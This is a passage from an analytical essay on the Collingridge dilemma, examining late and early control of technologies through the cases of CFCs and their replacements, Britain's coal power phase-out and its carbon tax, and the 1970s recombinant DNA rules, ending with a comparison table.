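By 2010 the treaty had ended almost all permitted production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make foam. Old foam and equipment still leaked it, but the concentration in the air should have kept falling steadily. The atmosphere destroys about a fiftieth of its CFC-11 each year, so scientists can calculate current emissions from how fast the concentration falls.

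In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half since 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. The pattern of concentrations suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia. Within weeks the Environmental Investigation Agency published evidence that 18 Chinese firms were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam.

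Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues narrowed down the location a year later, using stations in South Korea and Japan that recorded spikes of the gas when the wind blew from particular areas. The records showed that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. The rest could have come from places too far from any station to detect.

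The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed illegal workshops. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–2012 level, according to measurements published in 2021. Scientists took about five years to discover the violation, and emissions dropped about a year after that.

The countries' own reports had revealed none of this. The scientists at the measuring stations, unlike Kehoe, did not depend on the producers. The same checks have exposed other gaps. Reported emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of making a refrigerant, do not match atmospheric estimates, KT Press reports. The treaty's definition of production also leaves out chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. Emissions from these are higher than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

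### Replacements that warm the climate

Companies replaced CFCs partly with HCFCs, which contain chlorine but mostly break down before they reach the stratosphere. Governments allowed these as a temporary measure and later phased them out too, bringing the dates forward by adjustment in 2007. The next replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

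Governments could have foreseen the warming from HFCs, unlike the ozone damage from CFCs. In 1975 Veerabhadran Ramanathan had shown that CFCs trap heat, and the Montreal Protocol's preamble mentions possible effects on the climate. Accepting the warming from HFCs was defensible, because the most common HFC in car air conditioners traps about 1,400 times as much heat as the same weight of carbon dioxide over a century, while the CFC it replaced traps about 10,000 times as much. The mistake was to leave HFCs unlimited while demand for cooling was growing worldwide.

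HFCs were not on the treaty's list, so governments could not correct this with an adjustment and had to amend the treaty, which was much slower. Several countries proposed limits in 2009, the members adopted them at Kigali in Rwanda in October 2016, and they came into force at the start of 2019. The Kigali Amendment commits countries to cut their use of HFCs by 80 per cent or more by 2047. The World Meteorological Organization counted 164 ratifications by September 2025 and expected the amendment to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. Now that HFCs are on the list, governments can tighten these limits without another ratification.

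The amendment limits new gas but does not remove the gas already in people's air conditioners. Vietnam alone had about 49,000 tonnes of HCFCs and HFCs in its equipment in 2024, according to an expert cited by VietnamPlus. If all of that gas escaped, it would warm the climate as much as 85 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

### Why producers gave way

Fewer than twenty companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. Regulators could control the supply by watching a small number of factories instead of inspecting every hairspray and refrigerator. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could survive without them.

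DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop producing CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer. Kehoe had made much the same promise about lead in 1925. For years DuPont's promise changed nothing, and the company scaled back its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded. The substitutes would cost more, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal and cheap.

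A treaty changed that calculation, because if every country limited CFCs, DuPont's competitors would face the same limits and its customers would need the expensive replacements, which large chemical companies were best placed to make. In 1986 DuPont publicly supported international limits. In March 1988, days after the international panel reported thinning ozone in the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The producers' interest also helps explain the shift towards HFCs, since a company earns more from a new patented gas than from butane or a hand pump.

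### Quick to stop, slow to repair

The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if governments kept their policies. The Antarctic recovery may come later, as researchers now expect the hole to recover by the 2070s, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

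A single year gives little information about the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest since the early 1990s, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which kept a larger area cold enough for the reactions that destroy ozone. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the level of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, measured against the level before the hole appeared.

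CFCs support the dilemma's claim that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early, but contradict much of its claim that an established technology is hard to control. They had been on sale for more than forty years before anyone identified the danger, yet richer countries stopped making nearly all of them within 11 years of the discovery of the ozone hole. But a technology is corrigible only if people can also repair its damage quickly, and the ozone layer will need most of a century to recover.

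Collingridge's four signs of inflexibility would not have predicted this. A spray can is small and cheap, takes little time to make and needs no special infrastructure. The delay came from the atmosphere, which destroys the gas slowly. Still, chemists in 1930 knew that CFCs were volatile and hardly reacted with anything, so even without knowing about ozone they could have concluded that nobody would be able to recover the gas once it had escaped. Persistence would be a sensible fifth sign, although in 1930 it would have seemed a weak reason to reject a gas that stopped refrigerators from poisoning people.

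## Coal power in Britain: removing an entrenched energy source

Cars and refrigerators stayed much the same when refiners replaced lead with other octane boosters and manufacturers replaced CFCs with other gases, but coal power had far more attached to it, including mines, railways and whole towns. Britain opened the world's first coal-fired power station at Holborn Viaduct in London in 1882, according to Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal*. Coal met 97 per cent of the country's electricity demand in 1920, and its share did not fall below 90 per cent until 1957.

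The case hardly tests the claim that a technology's harms are hard to predict early, because Londoners had complained about coal smoke long before there were power stations. In December 1952 a four-day smog killed about 4,000 people in London, and Parliament passed the Clean Air Act in 1956. The Act dealt mainly with smoke from homes and factories. The state electricity board later moved power generation out of the cities to very large stations near the mines, and most of these stations opened between 1966 and 1972. Electricity generation from coal peaked in 1980, 28 years after the smog.

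### Two falls

Coal's share of British electricity fell from 65 per cent to 32 per cent in the 1990s. The government had just privatised the electricity industry, and the new companies built gas-fired power stations because gas had become cheaper. A 1988 European rule on sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, also made coal stations more expensive to run. Coal's share then rose and fell with the price of gas for more than a decade, until a second large fall began after 2012.

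| Year | Coal's share of UK electricity generation |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 40% |
| 2013 | about 37% |
| 2014 | about 30% |
| 2015 | 22% |
| 2016 | 9% |
| 2017 | 7% |
| 2018 | 5% |
| 2019 to 2022 | about 2% each year |
| 2023 | about 1.3% |
| 2024 | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 0% |

The last two figures come from the electricity chapters of the UK government's official energy digest, *Chapter 5* (2025) and *Chapter 5* (2026). The 2023 figure is calculated from the 2025 chapter, and pv magazine (2021) gives the official figure for 2020 as 1.8 per cent. The figures for 2013 and 2014 are approximate because their source, Macrotrends' *U.K. Coal Usage/Consumption 1960-2025*, also counts gases made from coal. Britain's last coal power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, closed on 30 September 2024. Mayo (2024) reports in *The UK's journey to a coal power phase-out* that emissions from the power sector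 had fallen by three-quarters in 12 years.

Measuring from 2012 makes the fall in coal power look steeper than it was. Gas was expensive that year, so power stations burned 31 per cent more coal than in 2011, according to the UK government's *Coal in 2012* (2013). Coal's share of electricity generation was about 30 per cent in both 2011 and 2014, then fell unusually fast to 9 per cent in 2016.

### Six causes

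The fleet was old because Britain added no new coal-fired capacity after 1986. In 2008 a local council approved a new coal station at Kingsnorth in Kent, where protesters had climbed the chimney of the existing station. The following year the government ruled out new coal stations that did not capture their carbon dioxide, and in 2010 the developer, E.On, cancelled the project.

European pollution limits that took effect in 2008 then required owners either to fit expensive equipment to clean a station's exhaust or to run the station for a limited number of hours and close it by the end of 2015. Many owners of old stations chose to close them.

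In April 2013 Britain introduced a carbon price floor, which taxed the carbon dioxide from power stations on top of the price they already paid in the European carbon market. That market price had collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis. The tax rose from about £5 a tonne to £18 in April 2015. The stations that are cheapest to operate normally run first, so the tax could move gas ahead of coal. A typical British coal station emits about 0.89 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour (MWh) and a gas station about 0.4, so a tax of £18 a tonne adds about £16 per MWh to the cost of coal power and £7 to the cost of gas power. If coal had been cheaper by less than £9 per MWh, the gas station now ran first.

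The carbon tax could shift generation from coal to gas only if gas was already nearly as cheap. Gas prices fell sharply between 2013 and 2016, just as the tax rose. Britain also had idle gas power stations, many of them built in the boom of the 1990s. In 2016 coal stations generated 60 per cent less than the year before, while the combined share of renewables and nuclear power hardly changed, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show UK progress on low carbon energy slowing down*. Gas must have replaced most of the lost coal power that year.

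Subsidised wind did more over a longer period. Gas's share of British electricity hardly grew over the decade in which coal disappeared, from 29.5 per cent in 2015 to 31.8 per cent in 2025. Between 2008 and 2023, renewable generation rose by 113 TWh and demand fell by 83 TWh, according to Carbon Brief's *UK electricity from fossil fuels drops to lowest level since 1957*. Without the extra wind power and the lower demand, Britain would have replaced coal mainly by burning more gas.

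The closure date probably did the least to cut coal generation. In November 2015 the energy secretary, Amber Rudd, announced that coal power would end by 2025, and in 2021 the government moved the deadline to October 2024. Coal's share of generation had already fallen to about 22 per cent by the first announcement, and owners who closed stations over the next few months were responding to older rules and prices. Carbon Brief counts the date among the main reasons for the phase-out because it allowed companies to plan. The date did give owners a reason not to pay for major repairs, but by 2021 coal supplied only about 2 per cent of generation.

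### How much was the tax responsible for?

Three groups of economists have estimated the effect of the carbon tax, and their answers differ by a factor of four.

In *How Effective Is Carbon Pricing?*, Abrell, Kosch and Rausch (2021) estimated that Britain's carbon tax cut emissions by 6.2 per cent between 2013 and 2016 by replacing 46 TWh of coal power with gas. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly power station data and compared its predictions with and without the tax. The effect depended mainly on the relative prices of coal and gas and only to a limited extent on the tax rate.

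Gugler, Haxhimusa and Liebensteiner (2023), in *Carbon pricing and emissions*, compared hourly emissions in the year before and the year after each of three increases in the tax. The tax rose at midnight on a known date each April, while demand and wind power change gradually, which helped them separate its effect from theirs. They found a total cut in emissions of 26 per cent, with old, inefficient coal stations reacting the most.

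Leroutier (2021), in *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation*, estimated what Britain's emissions would have been without the tax. She used a weighted average of five European countries, with Ireland counting for about half and Slovakia for a quarter, that closely matched Britain's emissions per person from 2005 to 2012. After 2013, British emissions were on average between 20.5 and 26 per cent lower each year than this estimate. She applied the same method to 12 other countries that had not introduced such a tax, and Britain showed the largest change relative to how closely the method had fitted its earlier emissions. With only 13 countries, Britain would rank first by chance about one time in 13, so the test alone is not very strong.

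Most of the disagreement is about closures. Abrell and colleagues assumed that stations would have closed anyway, so they measured only how the tax changed the use of stations that stayed open. Leroutier attributes about a third of the effect to stations that stayed open, another third to stations that closed or were never built because of the tax, and the rest to stations that had already agreed to close under the European rules. Those rules applied in other countries too, but Leroutier cites research showing that 60 per cent of the stations that accepted limited hours kept running after 2015, whereas those in Britain mostly closed on time or early. The pollution limits therefore seem to have needed the tax to be effective.

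Gugler and colleagues point out that Leroutier's method can count the effects of other changes unique to Britain, such as unusually fast growth in wind power, as effects of the tax. Leroutier did estimate the effects of several other British policies, and her lower figure excludes them. Gugler and colleagues also summarise a simulation by Ofgem, the energy regulator, in which carbon pricing ranked first, subsidies for renewables second, and pollution limits and energy-saving policies well behind.

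None of these studies divides the fall among all six causes, and it is doubtful that anyone could do so meaningfully. The tax had more effect when gas was cheap, and the pollution limits closed stations that were too old to be worth repairing. If two causes work only together, the whole effect can be attributed to either one.

### Who paid

Households paid part of the tax through their electricity bills. Leroutier cites an estimate that generators passed on about 60 per cent of it in wholesale prices. A trade site's article, Electricity Forum's *British carbon tax leads to 93% drop in coal-fired electricity*, estimates that it added about £39 to bills in 2018. Much of this money went to the Treasury, so it was more a transfer than a loss to the country. Abrell and colleagues estimated that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide cost consumers and fossil-fuel generators about €18 between them.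 On their estimate of 26 million tonnes avoided, the total is under half a billion euros over four years.

The government reduced costs for heavy industry by giving large electricity users about £100 million in compensation over the first two years, and in 2014 it froze the carbon tax at £18 per tonne of CO2 after businesses complained about foreign competition. The generating companies had supported the policy, probably because many also owned gas or nuclear stations that gained from it, much as DuPont gained from limits on CFCs. Coal stations that had run for over 40 years had already repaid their construction costs. Drax, the largest, converted four of its six units to burn wood pellets, with public subsidy, so its owners did not have to abandon the site. The climate benefit of the conversion is uncertain.

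Most mining jobs disappeared long before Britain stopped using coal power. British coal mining employed more than 700,000 people in the 1950s, under 300,000 by the mid-1970s and under 50,000 by 1990. The historian Ewan Gibbs told Carbon Brief that the earlier losses were relatively bearable because miners could find work in factories. The pit closures that set off the 1984 strike were harder to bear, and many former mining towns are still poor.

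More than nine-tenths of the mining jobs of the 1950s had already gone when coal still supplied 65 per cent of British electricity, so closing power stations cannot have caused those losses. The switch to gas did cause some later ones, because the new private generators bought less coal, and in 1992 the government announced that 31 pits would close, with the loss of about 30,000 jobs. By 2012 Britain mined 17 million tonnes of coal and imported 45 million. When the coal stations closed over the next 12 years, most of the mines that lost business were abroad, and few people in Britain had mining jobs to defend. An account of the phase-out that begins in 2012 will therefore make it look much less disruptive than it was.

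### Why the age of a power station matters

Since the construction money is spent either way, what it costs to close a station depends on the years of cheap running that remain:

cost of closing = (r − c) × Q × n

Here r is the replacement's cost per megawatt-hour (MWh), c is the existing station's running cost per MWh, Q is the existing station's yearly output and n is the number of years it has left. The table uses invented figures for two stations that each produce 5 million MWh a year. New wind power costs £50 per MWh. The younger station is more efficient, so it emits 0.75 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, compared with 0.89 for the older one.

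| | Old station | Young station |
|---|---|---|
| Years left | 5 | 35 |
| Running cost per MWh | £40 | £32 |
| Cost of closing it now | £250 million | £3.15 billion |
| Running cost per MWh with an £18 carbon tax | £56 | £45.50 |
| Running cost per MWh with a £300 million filter and no tax | £52 | £33.70 |

Closing the young station costs over 12 times as much. Allowing for interest would narrow the gap but leave it very large. The policies Britain used would also affect the two stations differently. Either the tax or the filter makes the old station more expensive than wind, so its owner closes it. The owner of the young station can spread the cost of the filter over 35 years, pay the tax and carry on, so the pollution rule would make that station cleaner without closing it.

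### Countries with younger stations or working mines

British companies could have built new coal stations around 2010, as German and American companies did. Three new Dutch coal stations began running in 2015, the year Britain's carbon tax reached its full rate. Their owners expected decades of income, so they had far more to lose from closing early than the owners of Ratcliffe-on-Soar, a British station that dated from 1968.

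Germany also still had a lignite industry, which mines soft brown coal next to the stations that burn it. Coal companies and unions slowed the decline there. Germany's 2020 coal exit law gave the country until 2038 to stop burning coal for power, promised more than €4 billion to lignite companies and set aside up to €40 billion for the mining regions. Britain's phase-out included no comparable payment to mining regions because most of its mines had closed before the policy began.

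Not every country can switch to gas as cheaply as Britain did. A study cited by Leroutier found that many European countries could replace all their coal power with idle gas capacity, Russia and the United States 40 to 50 per cent, and China and India only 6 to 12 per cent. China and India also have many coal stations built since 2000 and far more miners than Britain had in 2012, and they accounted for most of the 604 gigawatts of coal capacity under development worldwide in 2024. A British-style carbon tax would raise prices there without closing many stations, unless wind, solar and storage became cheap enough to undercut existing coal stations. Misum's *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonization* (2023), a summary of Leroutier's published paper, adds that Britain had few cables to other countries, which limited how much power it could import from stations that paid no such tax.

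Britain shows that a country can remove an entrenched energy system, though it did so in stages. Mining jobs went first, then half the generation, then the rest, and the grid stayed because it can carry electricity from any source. The process was slow, as the control horn predicts, taking 72 years from the 1952 smog to the last closure, much of it because governments chose other priorities. Collingridge wrote as if control only becomes more expensive as a technology ages, but in Britain it was cheapest when the stations were wearing out and somebody would have had to pay for new ones anyway. Each replacement is another chance to choose something else, and Britain took its chance when the Kingsnorth plan collapsed. A country that opens a coal station in 2026 may not have another chance as cheap until the 2060s.

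## Recombinant DNA: control before the risks were known

Scientists limited their own work on recombinant DNA within two years of first reporting the technique, when it had no commercial use and nobody had shown that it could hurt anyone. By contrast, governments limited leaded petrol, CFCs and coal power only after decades of use.

Recombinant DNA is DNA that researchers have joined from two sources. In a typical experiment of the 1970s, a biologist took a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, out of a bacterium and cut it open with an enzyme. She cut up the DNA of another species, perhaps a frog, in the same way and mixed the two. Some of the loops closed with a piece of frog DNA inside, and when she put them back into bacteria, the bacteria copied the frog DNA every time they divided. The added DNA usually amounted to less than a thousandth of the bacterium's own DNA, according to Talbot's *Development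 of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

### The halt of 1974

The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and can pass genes to other bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to give it DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. Some colleagues asked what would happen if the altered bacteria got into people and caused cancer years later. Berg cancelled the experiment, as Time's *Doomsday* reported.

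In June 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy set up a committee under Berg. Its eleven members published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

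- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that such strains did not already carry;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They also asked researchers to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria. They wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint a committee to write safety rules, and they proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

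The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Several of them, including Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped to invent the technique. They stopped their own work on a suspicion of harm, whereas the sellers of leaded petrol in 1925 had wanted proof before they gave it up. Many of their colleagues protested, but the halt was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It also caused little disruption, since no factory, product or customer yet depended on the experiments.

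### What the Asilomar meeting decided

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. The 150 people there included 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers, according to the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a draft assessment of the later rules' environmental effects. They had to decide whether to end the halt and, if so, on what terms.

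The organisers could not say how likely any of the feared accidents was, and *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) gave "this ignorance" as their reason for caution. Participants still agreed that most of the work should go ahead behind barriers that matched the suspected risk. The barriers would be strictest at the beginning, and scientists would revise each experiment's risk grade up or down as they learned more. A few experiments would stay off limits, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous germs.

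Five years before Collingridge's book, the meeting made roughly the kind of decision he would recommend. Its members chose rules they expected to correct instead of trying to forecast the harm, and they listed what they needed to find out, beginning with how long laboratory bacteria survive outdoors.

They also backed a new kind of barrier, which they called biological containment. Besides keeping bacteria in with filters and air locks, researchers would breed strains that could not live outside the laboratory, for instance because they died in sunlight or needed nutrients that are scarce in nature. CFCs did lasting damage because the gas survives for decades after it escapes. Escaped bacteria might multiply, which could be worse, so the scientists set out to prevent that in advance.

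### How the NIH rules worked

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3.

| Level | What it required |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary good practice of a hospital laboratory |
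| P2 | Safety cabinets for some procedures, such as those that throw droplets into the air |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in and not out |
| P4 | An isolated laboratory where scientists work through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets |
| EK1 | K-12, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the gut |
| EK2 | A weakened system in which, by laboratory tests, the added DNA has no more than one chance in 100 million of surviving outside |
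| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals or people |

Every permitted experiment needed both a P level and an EK level. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) set out the combinations. Those below applied when a researcher inserted an unsorted mixture of another organism's DNA into *E. coli*.

| Source of the DNA | Containment |
|---|---|
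| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates, such as frogs | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P3 and EK3, or P4 and EK2 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because it might contain hidden viruses that infect people, or genes that would work in the human body. Bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* ranked lowest because the experiment would probably produce only combinations that had already occurred in nature.

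A researcher who purified a piece of DNA to 99 per cent and showed that it contained no harmful genes could lower either the physical containment (P) or the biological containment (EK) by one level. Bird DNA then needed P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1. This gave researchers a reason to find out what they were handling. At the highest levels, however, the rules were close to a ban. By January 1977 the NIH had not approved any EK3 system, so work with unsorted primate DNA needed a P4 laboratory, and very few existed.

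The NIH prohibited six kinds of experiment, among them inserting genes for very powerful toxins and releasing any recombinant organism into the environment. It enforced the rules through its grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazard and describe their precautions, and a committee at each university had to certify the laboratory. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules for the research they paid for. The rules did not bind private companies, although most complied voluntarily. Talbot reports that members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

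### Frozen for two and a half years, then revised every few months

The NIH intended to review the guidelines at least once a year. But it had not written a procedure for changing them, and they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. Donald Fredrickson, the agency's director at the time, admits this in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. He thought they clearly needed revising within six months.

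In June 1977 experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. But the new rules did not take effect until January 1979. In the formula for the cost of a mistake, the time to discover it (t₁) was about six months and the time to correct it (t₂) was about two years.

Much of the delay came from people outside the laboratories who wanted a say. Environmental law required the NIH to publish an impact statement, which agencies usually prepared for projects such as dams. The campaign group Friends of the Earth sued to stop all recombinant research. Another lawsuit sought to block an experiment to measure the risk by testing whether bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus could infect mice. The NIH held hearings, mailed a 136-page proposal to more than 2,500 people and studied 170 replies. Britain had less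 text to rewrite because it had begun with a short set of minimum rules and added to them case by case.

The 1978 version corrected this fault with a standing procedure:

1. Anybody may propose a change, and the NIH publishes the proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee meets.
2. The committee considers the proposal and any written comments in public, and votes.
3. A federal official makes the final decision and publishes it.

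Talbot counts thirteen published revisions from then until August 1982, about one every three and a half months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the most important.

| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments and none for the safest; a procedure for revision |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies |
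| November 1980 | Lower containment for other hosts |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | A simpler text, still compulsory for institutions with NIH money |

The NIH kept revising its guidelines, publishing a new full text in 1994 and amending it five times by October 1997, according to the agency's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1997). Some later changes dealt with gene transfer into patients, which nobody was attempting in 1976.

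The relaxation had a reasonable basis, since foreign genes are usually a burden to a bacterium. The NIH calculated in its 1976 draft that a strain growing 10 per cent more slowly than its rivals would shrink from 90 per cent of a population to one in a million in about 200 generations. If the bacteria divide every hour, that takes eight to ten days. The main exception is a gene that helps the bacterium, such as one for antibiotic resistance, which the committee had singled out in 1974. Some experiments still needed the NIH's approval in 1982.

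### Good management or luck?

Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* sorts risks by how much people know about them and how much power they have to act. It explains why scientists and officials could control the risks of recombinant DNA so early. They knew very little about the danger. Specialists disagreed about whether a catastrophe was even possible, and comparisons with familiar germs settled little. But the danger came from research rather than a product on sale, so the means of control were unusually strong. Public funders could attach conditions to grants, and their rules influenced private laboratories too. The researchers were few, knew one another and could argue about the risks in detail without much inflammatory language.

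He leaves open how much credit the scientists deserve. They may have assessed the risk responsibly and managed it well. But if they knew as little as they said, their assessment may have been closer to a ritual, and their decision to go ahead may have been a gamble that happened to turn out well.

The safe outcome does not show which of these readings is right. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. This is good evidence that the experiments were safe, but not that the rules made them safe, because harmless bacteria would have done no damage under any rules.

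The 1975 decision looks better than a blind gamble, given what people knew then. A barrier can contain an organism even if nobody knows what it would do outside. Designing one only requires some knowledge of how bacteria escape and survive, and microbiologists had decades of experience with that. The scientists also held back the experiments with the worst imaginable results and tried the others first. The barriers could still have failed, and nobody knew how bad a failure would be, so luck played a part.

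### Who was in the room

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned against letting the NIH regulate research it paid for, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. He compared the scientists at Asilomar to arsonists forming their own fire brigade. The committee that drafted the rules began with 14 members, all scientists. When its chairman telephoned Fredrickson, the NIH director, in December 1975 to say that the draft was finished, he learned that Fredrickson wanted a public hearing and came back crestfallen to tell the others. Outsiders gained a real share of the seats only with the 1978 revision, which reserved at least six of 25 for people with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment.

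Critics also object that the scientists asked too narrow a question. The Asilomar meeting dealt with laboratory accidents. Its statement mentions that serious problems might arise later in industry, medicine and agriculture, but makes no recommendations on whether to release altered organisms or change human genes. Laboratory safety was arguably the only question that could not wait, but the others became harder to settle as money came into the field, particularly after June 1980, when the US Supreme Court ruled that companies could patent genetically engineered organisms.

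One test of what ordinary citizens would have decided came in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the higher-risk recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months while a citizens' board studied it. The members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none of them knew anything about the subject when they started. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few additions. One city is weak evidence, but these citizens reached much the same answer as the scientists.

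Other critics thought the early rules needlessly strict. Johnson reports that by 1978 they had been found to be so. Fredrickson, who largely agrees, regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Some of what the molecular biologists did not know in 1975 was therefore already known to others, and inviting those experts would have helped. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed with Allan Campbell that the rules become a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee kept them compulsory, voting 17 to 3 for a rival plan. Nobody can calculate the value of the experiments that researchers put off, but bacteria were making human insulin by the end of the 1970s, so the delay did not cripple the field.

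The history of recombinant DNA supports Collingridge's claim that a technology's harms are hard to predict, because leading experts feared harms that have not appeared. But it counts against his further claim that people therefore cannot justify early control. A seven-month halt was a small enough sacrifice that a plausible fear justified it, and the rules that followed could be loosened once the fear faded. This approach depended on a funder, the NIH, with power over nearly everyone doing the work. The NIH had no such power over private companies, and Congress never provided it.

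## What made late control cheap or expensive in these cases

Rules on recombinant DNA caused little disruption beyond delaying some experiments, because nothing yet depended on the technique. Governments acted late on the other four technologies, and the cost varied widely.

| | Leaded petrol (US) | Nuclear power (Germany) | CFCs (richer countries) | Coal power (Britain) | Recombinant DNA (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
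| First credible warning | 1925 | 1957 | 1974 | 1952 | 1973 |
| First binding control | 1973 | 1959 | 1978 | 1956 | 1976 |
| Removal or settlement | 1996 | 2023 | 1996 | 2024 | Never removed; rules largely settled in 1981 |
| Years from warning to control | 48 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Years from control to removal or settlement | 23 | 64 (21 from the exit law) | 18 | 68 | 5 |
| Substitutes | Known from the start, but dearer | Coal and imports at once, wind and solar gradually | At once for sprays, much later for refrigerators | Idle gas stations, then wind | None needed |
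| Producers | A few makers of the additive, many refiners | Four companies | Fewer than 20 | A small number of generators | A few laboratories in 1974, thousands by 1983 |
| Could the harm be undone? | Blood lead fell within years, but injury to children lasts | Not after a large accident; waste lasts for millennia | Yes, over most of a century | Smoke clears in days, carbon dioxide takes centuries | No harm appeared |
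| Price of late control | Under a cent a gallon in 1986 | €3–8 billion a year | Low for sprays, higher for other uses | About €18 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided | Not applicable |

A warning counts as credible here if independent experts had publicly explained how the harm would reach people, or if somebody had counted the victims. The credible warning for lead dates from the Surgeon General's conference, and the one for CFCs from Molina and Rowland's calculation. For coal, it dates from the smog of 1952 because of the death toll, although Londoners had complained of smoke for centuries. For nuclear power, it dates from an American government study that estimated the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people. For recombinant DNA, it dates from the vote at the New Hampshire conference.

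A binding control here means a national or international rule with legal or financial force, which excludes New York City's early ban on leaded petrol and the voluntary halt to some recombinant DNA research in 1974. West Germany passed a licensing law for reactors before any of them supplied power, and in 2002 Germany passed the law to close them. The American ban on most CFC sprays came nine years before the Montreal Protocol. Britain's Clean Air Act of 1956 dealt mainly with homes and factories, so using that date makes the control of power stations look earlier than it was. Removal means the end of legal sale or use, apart from exemptions. Recombinant DNA was never removed, so its last date is the year the NIH exempted most work with the standard laboratory strain from its guidelines.

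These figures depend heavily on the start and end dates chosen. Coal's 72 years fall to nine if counted from the British government's announcement of the closure date. Lead's 71 years rise to 96 if counted until the last country gave up leaded petrol for cars. *The Leaded Gasoline Case Study* (2011), by the campaign group Probe International, reports that American refiners exported leaded petrol as their home market shrank, so part of the American reduction was a shift in sales to other countries.

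The delays came at different stages. The first national rule on lead came almost half a century after the warning. Coal and nuclear power had rules within four years of the warning but then stayed in use for more than sixty years, so regulating a technology early doesn't necessarily end its use early.

### Knowledge and control as separate conditions

Collingridge argued that knowledge of a technology grows over time while control over it declines. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson treats knowledge and control as separate conditions that vary from case to case. The knowledge conditions hold when people understand what the risk is, which activities cause it and what an intervention would do. The control conditions hold when a society has the technical skill, administrators, legal authority and political support to intervene. He describes three types of risk that have been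 easier to manage and three that have been harder.

| Type | Knowledge | Control | Where the five cases fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier: familiar harm mechanism | Good | Varies with the politics | Coal smoke; lead at high doses |
| Easier: built-in precaution | Weak | Strong | Reactor safety |
| Easier: risk from research itself | Very weak | Very strong | Recombinant DNA in the laboratory |
| Harder: new harm mechanism | Weak and disputed at first | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | CFCs; acid rain from coal; lead at low doses |
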